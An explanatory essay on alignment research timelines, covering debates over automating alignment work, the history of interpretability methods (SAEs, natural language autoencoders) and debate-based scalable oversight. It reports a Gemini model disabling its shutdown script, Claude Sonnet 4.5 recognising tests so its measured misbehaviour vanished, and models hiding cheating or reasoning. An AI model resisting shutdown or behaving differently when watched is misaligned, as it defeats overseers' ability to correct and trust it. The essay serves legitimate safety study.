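Developers need to be able to check an AI researcher's work even if it is honest, because they improve it by rewarding good work. If they can't recognise good work, they may teach it to flatter them or to cheat. Carlsmith divides research by how people check it. Sometimes they can measure progress with a single number, such as how well a model predicts text, which is one reason capabilities research may be easier to automate. In experimental science, people can test an interpretation by making further predictions, and they have a good record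 of telling strong work from weak. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall plan for safety, people can check work only by thinking and arguing about it. They have a poor record of doing so, and alignment researchers already disagree about which work in their field is good.

Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first. AI systems could test methods of checking, study what happens inside models and look for signs of scheming. The results would help people decide how far to trust AI systems with conceptual work. The plan depends on reaching an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about this, but assumes that the whole path to a safe superintelligence will require more conceptual work.

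Soares used general relativity to show how long new concepts take to develop. Carlsmith observes that relativity, though conceptual, made predictions that people could test, which made it easier to check. Both can be right, because a theory can take years to find and still be easy to check. Einstein worked on general relativity for eight years, and astronomers then made a famous test of it during a single eclipse.

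The research that AI could speed up most may be the hardest to check. AI could do conceptual work quickly because it involves little waiting, but people would struggle to judge the result. Experiments give clearer answers but take calendar time. Carlsmith gives an example that could be especially slow and expensive. If the first stage of training, on text, produced schemers, researchers might have to repeat that stage in many different ways to learn how to avoid producing them.

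For these reasons, Carlsmith argues that even if AI systems do all the alignment work, "it still matters how much time they have". Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush through automated research while capabilities are exploding.

### Less time when it is worth the most

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe an argument for it that uses both of these ideas. If alignment research needs more capable models, both to study and to do the work, then slowing AI down also slows alignment research, and little is lost by going faster.

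A race brings the useful models sooner but leaves less time to use them. Suppose the danger threshold is a time horizon of 320 hours. The table shows, for different doubling times, how many months pass between the first models worth studying and that threshold. The numbers are again invented.

| Horizon of the first models worth studying | Doublings left | Months, if doubling takes 10 | Months, if doubling takes 5 | Months, if doubling takes 2.5 |
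|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 4 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 80 hours | 2 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 160 hours | 1 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 240 hours | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Doubling twice as fast halves the time at every level of capability. The table also shows that researchers have much less time if only nearly dangerous models are worth studying. They may have the 20 months in the first row if today's models already show the important failures, as Amodei believes, but only two months if those failures first appear at 240 hours. Two months would be enough for one round of research in which a team trains a model for three weeks and examines it for another three.

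A faster race might come with more chips, and so with more AI researchers. Twice as many researchers working for half as long would put in the same number of researcher-years, but they would have time for only half as many consecutive training runs. Racing therefore hurts the serial part of the work most. Researchers can keep studying a model after stronger ones appear, which makes up for some of the lost time, but their findings may then arrive too late to influence how developers build and use the stronger models.

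Racing could help if the leader stopped at the right moment. In the pseudonymous post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) says Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then spend its lead on alignment research. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. CA23 expects the lead to be under a month. As Carlsmith notes, a developer who slows down alone gets only as much time as its lead provides, which may not be much if everyone is racing to get a lead.

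Amodei's own figures suggest that no American company could gain a year or two by delaying alone. In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes him as calling that delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The year or two he wants would require competitors to slow down too, so he asks for legislation and international agreements.

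The answer to Soares's warning about the brink therefore depends on how far below the danger threshold models become useful for alignment research. If the gap is large, developers can slow down early, while they still have some margin for error. Otherwise, they have to recognise the right moment and persuade their rivals to stop with them, and Soares gave good reasons to doubt that they would.

### What would change people's minds

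*Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* lists among its crucial questions whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research and how its difficulty rises with capability. Researchers could get some evidence on the second question by checking how long their methods keep working. They could take a method that stops one model from cheating, freeze it, and apply it to successors one, two and three doublings later. If it keeps working with small repairs, lessons from today's models carry over to later ones, and Amodei's year or two looks more reasonable. He should lose confidence if each generation fails in ways not seen in the previous one, or if a year of well-funded work leaves the same failures as common as ever. A model that hides its cheating better could also pass the test, so the researchers would need additional evidence that doesn't rely on its behaviour.

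Soares and the AI Futures Project could become less pessimistic if AI systems made a series of discoveries, each depending on the one before, that experts had expected to take many years. The results would have to include a new concept as well as many experiments, and the concept would have to correctly predict how unfamiliar models behave. Many good but separate findings should not change Soares's mind much, since he already accepts that such work is easy to divide up.

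Carlsmith's hopes depend on people being able to check alignment research done by AI, and researchers can test that without waiting for a dangerous AI. They could ask one AI to write alignment studies with subtle, deliberate flaws, mix these with honest studies, and count how many flaws expert reviewers catch with the help of other AI systems. If reviewers kept missing the flaws in experimental studies, where checking should be easiest, the plan to automate those studies first would look less promising. If reviewers did well on both experimental and conceptual work, Soares would have less reason to think that only people can do the slowest part.

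## How long interpretability has taken, from circuits to sparse autoencoders and after

The history of interpretability partly supports both sides. Researchers took six and a half years to get from clear pictures of what single neurons detect to a catalogue of features in a commercial language model, which looks like the slow serial work that Soares describes. But the later steps came within months of each other, and the central mathematical idea dated from 1996. How much of the time was unavoidable depends on what each step needed from the one before.

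### Circuits and superposition

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, layer by layer, and each number is the activity of one artificial neuron. In November 2017 Chris Olah and two colleagues at Google published a study of feature visualisation, a way to find out what a neuron in an image model detects. They started with an image of random noise and adjusted it step by step to make the neuron as active as possible. The result might be full of floppy ears or car wheels.

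Such a picture suggests what a neuron responds to, but doesn't explain how the network detects it. In March 2020 Olah's team, by then at OpenAI, began to publish its work on circuits, groups of connected neurons that do a recognisable job together. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei's 2025 essay, describes a circuit in which a car detector responds when wheel detectors are active below the car. Researchers had to know which neurons detect wheels before they could understand that circuit, so this step did depend on the one before.

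Amodei and Olah then left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, where Olah's team turned from images to language. In December 2021 the team published a mathematical framework for transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models. The framework splits the calculations of a very small transformer into paths that researchers can study separately. The team found simple mechanisms for copying and for continuing patterns. One makes "Lovelace" more likely after "Ada" if "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in the text.

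But most neurons in these models responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. Image models also had such neurons, including a famous one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The team's explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept, or feature, its own combination of neurons.

Suppose a network has two neurons but needs three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

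A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If feature A is present at strength 2, the two neurons have activations (2, 0). The first neuron changes with all three features, so studying it alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together, because A, B and C at equal strength cancel out and leave both neurons at zero.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published in September 2022, trained tiny networks on artificial features to see whether they would represent more features than they had neurons. They did, provided each feature was rare enough. With five features and two neurons, the features formed the corners of a pentagon.

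### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition was the problem, researchers needed a way to separate the features again. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that people can inspect. Its encoder turns the activity h into a list z of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction ĥ of the original activity. Researchers train both parts to make this loss as small as possible on average:

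L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activity and the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. A larger λ gives shorter lists of features and worse reconstructions.

In the example with three features, let the activity be (2, 0) and λ be 0.1. The table compares four lists that the encoder could produce.

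| Strengths of A, B, C | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.95, 0, 0 | (1.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The second and third lists both reconstruct the activity perfectly, because B and C together cancel one unit of A. The penalty favours the correct list, which has a single feature. But slightly understating A lowers the loss a little further, so the penalty also shrinks A's value. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several newer designs that avoid this shrinkage.

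In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance, so training has to find them. The loss doesn't measure meaning, so someone has to read the texts in which a feature is most active and guess what it stands for.

In September and October 2023 two teams, one of them at Anthropic, independently reported that SAEs had found many readable features in small language models. Anthropic's model had only one layer. By May 2024 Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and in June OpenAI described an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. Amodei mentions one feature in Claude that stood for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively. Another stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a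 billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be a small fraction of the total.

### Tests against simple alternatives

A catalogue of features is valuable for safety if it helps people do something they could not do as well with methods that take less effort. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) took 500 concepts from the feature lists of existing SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. For each concept, an AI model wrote 144 training examples and about 72 test examples.

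The first task was to recognise passages that contained the concept. Some test passages lacked the concept but used a related word in a different sense. A method's score was the probability that it ranked a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The second task was to steer the model, for example by making it mention the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers to ordinary requests. An AI judge gave each response three marks out of two, for including the concept, following the request and writing fluently, and a low mark on any one sharply reduced the overall score.

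| Method | Recognising a concept | Steering the model (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Prompting an AI model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, with labelled examples to choose the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |

Difference in means is about the simplest method that uses a model's internal activity. Researchers average the activity over texts with a concept and over texts without it, then subtract the second average from the first. This method beat SAEs on both tasks. Even the best SAE feature, picked using labelled examples, recognised concepts only about as well as a program that counted words.

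Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic feature labels, which tended to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, support this explanation. When they used labelled data to select and label features, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA. That is a large improvement, though LoRA had scored well below prompting. Relying on labelled data also gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, which were supposed to find concepts without people supplying examples.

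In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test on a problem closer to safety. They trained detectors to recognise prompts from users who intend harm, even when the prompt contains a jailbreak, meaning text that tries to get round a model's safety training. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 others for testing, which came from different collections and used different jailbreaks. They expected SAEs to do best on these unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

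The results were the opposite. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's raw activity, scored more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, measured on the same scale as recognition in AxBench. A detector that used one SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. One with about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Probes also scored about 0.04 to 0.05 points lower on unfamiliar prompts when they used the SAE's reconstruction, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

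SAEs did help in one way. Their features revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected the data, which presumably improved the rival probe too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found flaws in data about as well with simpler methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, an informal account of that research, they recall that they were repeatedly misled by promising SAE results, whose advantage disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

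Smith and colleagues acknowledge that one failure on one task would prove little. They gave more weight to how rarely anyone had found a realistic task on which SAEs outperformed other methods. The team stopped prioritising basic SAE research but kept using SAEs to explore unexplained behaviour.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) helps explain why the trouble had been hard to see. It tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of these features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction error would have thought the method was working.

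### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from a problem that matters for safety, choosing a task on current models that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team aims to find out within about two weeks whether an approach is working.

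Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning instead of examining its internals. In one case, Google's Gemini disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read its reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

The team's main example of useful interpretability was Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, partly because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that accompanied this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The suppression itself may have made the model behave worse, but Nanda and colleagues doubt it. Interpretability had reached the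 fifth stage of maturity, in which it is used to make decisions about a deployed model, but SAEs had not done better than simpler steering.

Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged their progress by how well an SAE could reconstruct a model's activity from a small number of features. They now think they would have advanced much faster if they had tested SAEs on practical tasks. In the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 results, they learned little about whether SAEs could make that activity readable in general.

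One reader objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. If every project had to show results in two weeks, a field would do little of the conceptual work that Soares considers essential. The team accepts that some researchers should pursue ambitious basic science but suspects that too many already prefer it.

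### Descriptions in plain English

In May 2026 Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues). The method it introduces replaces the catalogue of features with ordinary sentences. It starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives the model's activity at one point in a text and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to recreate the activity. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds.

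They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activity)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Starting from the summaries and penalising the copies for drifting too far keeps the descriptions in recognisable English, which the reconstruction error alone does not require.

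Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in its checks on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before it published the method. Before release, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned a user whose first language was really Russian, well before any Russian appeared in the answer. This led the researchers to faulty training data, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

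The descriptions also contain invented details. If a text mentions a dynasty, the NLA may name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several neighbouring words, and check their conclusions with other methods. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that standard NLA training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. A modified training method kept the descriptions useful and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

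Researchers were much quicker to test NLAs against alternatives than they had been with SAEs. AxBench appeared 15 months after the first SAE results on language models, whereas Anthropic compared NLAs with other tools in the original publication. Several more evaluations followed within six months. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an open model had to infer facts such as the native language of people who had written essays in English. It answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activity than from the essays for almost all of 32 ways of asking. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports more mixed results. NLAs revealed the secret word in most models that researchers had trained to conceal one. They detected a broader kind of misalignment better than a method that used only the model's outputs,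 but less well than the best existing techniques.

It is harder to establish what a successful description proves. Anthropic found that descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) mention suspicion of a test more often during tests than in real use, and less often when researchers make the test more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the same pattern would appear if the model's internal activity merely tracked artificial wording or a benchmark's format. A description may therefore reflect a real internal state but mislabel it as a belief.

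### What two surveys consider established

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a January 2025 review by 29 researchers (Sharkey, Chughtai et al.), judged that the field was still far from most of its scientific and engineering goals. Two surveys from late 2026 show how much has and hasn't changed since then.

The October survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues finds that many apparent disagreements about SAEs come from studies that test different claims. A description of a feature may correctly predict which texts activate it, and the feature may be useful for steering a model or sorting texts, but neither result proves that the model uses the feature in its calculations. In one experiment the survey discusses, researchers changed a model's answer by editing its activity in a direction that seemed to represent a concept. The edit worked by activating a pathway the model had not been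 using, so its success pointed to the wrong mechanism.

The survey treats the evidence that people can interpret or use features as much stronger than the evidence about how models reason. This may be enough for auditing, because an investigator who finds faulty training data can confirm it by looking at the data, however they found it. But a developer who wants to rule out a hidden plan needs to know that a feature for deception would be active if the model were deceiving anyone, and steering a model successfully doesn't show that.

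In November Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer. By mid-2024, they write, the field had extracted features from models with billions of parameters. They are unsure whether present methods are suitable or sufficient for the most important failures that behavioural tests miss, and they treat false confidence from partial understanding as a separate risk. They also say the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow.

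### Which delays were necessary

The table gives the main steps, with times measured from publication to publication. The stages in brackets belong to the SAE programme, except the last, which interpretability researchers reached with simpler methods.

| Date | Step | Months since the previous step | What it needed from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Feature visualisation | – | – |
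| March 2020 | Circuits in an image model | 28 | Knowledge of what single neurons detect |
| December 2021 | Mathematical framework for transformers | 21 | The aim of finding circuits, but few of the results |
| September 2022 | Toy models of superposition (idea stated) | 9 | Examples of neurons that seemed to mix concepts |
| October 2023 | SAEs on small language models (first demonstration) | 13 | A reason to look for features spread over many neurons |
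| May 2024 | SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet (leading model) | 7 | A training method that worked on small models |
| January 2025 | AxBench (test against simple alternatives) | 8 | Trained SAEs |
| September 2025 | Checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (use in decisions) | 8 | Ways to change a model's internal activity |

The 86 months from feature visualisation to AxBench include a lot of waiting. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field published their work on sparse coding, which supplies the basic mathematics of SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to sparse, readable representations of sentences from 2018 as a precedent. In March 2021 Olshausen and three colleagues applied sparse coding to a transformer, two and a half years before the SAE results that made the approach popular. A well-funded team could probably have trained SAEs on small language models in 2019 or 2020, because the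 mathematics and the models were available, but someone would have had to see why this was worth doing.

The 21 months between the first circuits and the framework for transformers also seem longer than the research required. Transformers had been available to study since 2017. Part of the delay came from a small group of people leaving one company, founding another and changing what they studied. A larger field might have had a second group working on language in the meantime.

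Some interpretability work had to wait for better models. If a person spent five minutes on each of 30 million features, labelling them all would take more than a thousand working years. Anthropic used an AI system to label them, which would hardly have been possible before about 2023. NLAs depend even more on models that can write sensible descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that another researcher, Chalnev, developed a closely related method at about the same time, which suggests that the idea had recently become feasible. Fraser-Taliente's team didn't need a catalogue of SAE features to train their NLAs, so much of the work of 2023 and 2024 may not have been necessary for developing them.

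The work from September 2022 to May 2024 is the strongest candidate for research that had to be done in sequence. Researchers first had to suspect that features shared neurons, then find a way to separate them, and then show on a small model that a large, expensive attempt was worthwhile. This took 20 months, enough time for the time horizon to double four times at five months per doubling. More computing power might have shortened the work, but it would not have made sense to start with the large attempt.

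The eight-month delay before AxBench was easier to avoid. Anyone with an SAE in late 2023 could have compared it with a linear probe, and researchers might then have discovered the weaknesses of SAEs before many teams spent a year improving them. The delay came from the choice of what to measure, so hiring more people to reduce reconstruction error would not have prevented it.

Even the serial part of this research may have rested on a mistake. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the original circuits research, now argues that the team misread its evidence for superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes that ordinary design flaws muddled the neurons in the old image model, and that weak tools made the problem look worse. Design improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged made 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In 2023,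 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure. In a preliminary estimate for a modern open model, Cammarata puts the share of neurons with one main job at roughly 90%, counting positive and negative activity separately.

On this account, a neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts usually began by detecting one and later came to detect another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If so, researchers could study neurons directly, without training a sparse autoencoder first.

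This is an informal working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job rather than two, but it has some independent support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used ordinary neurons as detectors and for steering, without training anything extra. The neurons generally recognised harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons using automatic descriptions and the Jacobian lens, a technique from earlier in 2026 for reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had a more reliable version of the lens, described in *Circuits Updates*. Better tools of this kind may partly explain why neurons look more readable now than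 in 2023.

If Cammarata is right, the field spent about six years with a misleading concept, much as Soares feared. Soares expected a new generation to see through such confusions, but here one of the original researchers did. The episode also weakens the idea that only years of reflection can uncover a confusion like this. The team had published a single circuit as evidence that image models hide features in unrelated neurons, and Cammarata never saw a second, which many people could have searched for at the same time.

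### Amodei's forecast and the position in December 2026

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He hoped it would work like a brain scan, revealing tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Amodei feared that even 5 years might be too long, because AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

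The bet assumed that the field would stay on the course it was on when Amodei was impressed by SAEs and by new ways to trace circuits in language models. Anthropic, like DeepMind, has since changed course. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted substantially away from its long-term effort to understand networks completely. The team now concentrates more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned thoughts they do not write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

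One reason is that the need for interpretability has grown. Developers catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers therefore need interpretability to replace some of their existing checks, as well as to find problems they have never been able to see.

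A scan could be reliable without a complete theory of the network, so the change of course does not refute Amodei's forecast. But the forecast now depends largely on methods that did not exist when he made it. These methods have helped to find real faults in models before release, which puts interpretability at the fifth stage, but they are still well short of the 2027 goal. In the benchmark Anthropic used to compare NLAs with other tools, AI investigators had to find the problem in one deliberately misaligned model. To show that interpretability detects most problems, researchers would need to test many models with different hidden faults, including some unlike any the tools had been used on before, and count the false alarms as well as the faults found.

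## How long scalable oversight has taken, from debate on paper to experiments with strong models

Researchers wrote down the main ideas of scalable oversight in 2018, when no AI system could carry them out, whereas interpretability researchers could always start on whatever networks they had. The obvious experiment, a debate between AI systems in ordinary language, did not give good results until more than five years later.

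### Debate and amplification on paper

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by making them argue. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. A debate has five steps:

1. Two debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
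5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither has a reason to cooperate with the other.

Developers would train a model by having it debate a copy of itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. After training, the model could answer questions without a debate.

Suppose someone asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about passports, but a debater who wants to win has a reason to mention them. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

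Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need. A judge limited to fast calculations can check proposed solutions to many puzzles. If the judge hears a debate between two perfect players, it can correctly decide any problem in a larger class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

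Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of those are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, and Bob says which. She then divides that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge can settle that with a few sums and one test instead of a million tests.

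In the 2018 experiment, a small neural network acted as judge and had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels of each picture. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two programs with access to the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The program arguing for the right digit had to win against all nine wrong digits, and it did so for 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% with random choice to 85.2% with debate. In these debates, the opposing program had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the debate, accuracy with six pixels was 74.4%.

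Pixels are unusually easy evidence to judge, because a debater can choose misleading pixels but can't make them up. Irving and colleagues wanted debates in natural language, but wrote that dialogue systems were still far from human performance. They built a website where people could debate whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. In informal games they found lying extremely difficult, and they left formal experiments for later.

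*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described a related method called amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI system answer those, and the person combines their answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer by itself. This makes it slightly more capable, so it can help with slightly harder questions in the next round.

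Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program, rather than a person, split each question into smaller ones. The AI learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation for each question. It learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But they pointed out that the experiments could not show whether people can split up interesting real problems. In 2021 OpenAI used a related method to train GPT-3 to summarise whole books, a piece at a time.

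In November 2018, the research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* listed two open questions about debate: whether telling the truth is still easier than lying when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Progress on both was slow. In 2019, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* analysed mathematically when debate favours the truth, and the only later debate experiment in its related work also used an image classifier.

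### People in place of machines

Researchers can test debate without a capable AI by asking people to play the debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with each story, too little to read it. Some saw only the story, some also saw short quotations the writers had picked out, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Judges were more accurate when they saw the quotations, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy further.

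One possible reason was that the debaters did not respond to each other's arguments. The same group added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and gave the best 16 of 32 judges five minutes for each decision. Judges who saw no arguments were right 74.8% of the time, and those who read arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

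Another human experiment that year went better. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on both medical research and a lot of nonsense. Their position is much like that of anyone supervising a superhuman system, except that the experts can tell when they go wrong.

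Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of experts. Participants could chat freely with one of Anthropic's models. Some answered specialised exam questions, and others had five minutes to answer questions about a long story.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
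| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and model together clearly did better than either alone. But each column uses data from only four participants, because the researchers dropped one person from each group of five for doing too well without help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which people supervising a superhuman system would not. Even at maximum confidence, their combined vote was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions. Some participants had believed the model's convincing false claims.

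### Debates between language models

By 2023 language models could argue fluently, but not always well enough to help judges. That year, Michael and colleagues found that debate made judges more accurate when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

The first strong result with AI debaters followed within months. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate hard questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not see. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. In the main tests, both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the most capable models. Each debater wrote 16 drafts of every argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one.

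The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This matches what Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018, that persuasive skill would help a debater arguing for the truth more than one arguing for a lie when an opponent could reply.

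The judges in this experiment lacked information, though, which a debater could supply by quoting the decisive passage. A person supervising a superhuman AI might have all the relevant information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and difficult science questions, with language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but it gave little or no advantage on the other tasks. Even with a hidden text, debate was no better than letting the judge read it.

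Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, and judges were just as easily convinced when it chose the wrong one. In debates where one side could choose, judges resisted wrong choices much better. Most ordinary use of chatbots resembles consultancy because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person who decides whether to accept a single model's answer is in the position of the judge.

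In all these experiments, researchers prompted existing models to debate, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train models on the judge's decisions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an experiment that did this. On hard questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time after a debate, 62.0% after reading separate cases for the two answers without rebuttals, and 56.7% after consultancy. More than half of debate's gain over consultancy therefore came from hearing both sides. On easy questions, judges did about as well with rebuttals (82.5%) as without them (82.2%).

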